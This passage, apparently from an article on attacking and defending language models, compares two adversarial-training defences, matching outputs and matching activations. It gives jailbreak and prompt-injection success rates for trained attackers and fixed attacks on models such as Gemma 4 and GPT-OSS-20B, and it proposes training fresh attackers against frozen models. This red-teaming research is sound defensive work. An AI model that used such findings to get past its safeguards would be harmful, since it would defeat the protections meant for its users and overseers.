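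These attackers succeeded nearly every time against undefended models. Matching activations cut their success on jailbreaks to almost zero for three of the five models. Prompt injection was harder to stop, and neither defence was effective on Google's Gemma 4. The results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, show why testing with fixed attacks can be misleading. Matching outputs looked much safer on one collection of fixed prompt injections, where attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 29.6% for matching activations. But trained attackers succeeded 57.4% of the time against matching outputs and 37.0% against matching activations.

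The near-zero results are encouraging but weak evidence of robustness here as well, because an attacker that hardly ever succeeds has little to learn from. The gap between 5% and 87% in Yin's experiment came from changing how the attacker trained, with the victim unchanged.

The missing test, training a new attacker against a frozen model, should be affordable for small models. AdvGame's training took at most 48 hours on 16 GPUs, and the code for both AdvGame and MAGIC is public. OpenAI could run the same test on GPT-5.6, preferably with an attacker not derived from GPT-Red. Judging by OpenAI's experiments with fixed defenders, this attacker would probably be more effective than GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 but less effective against most other models.
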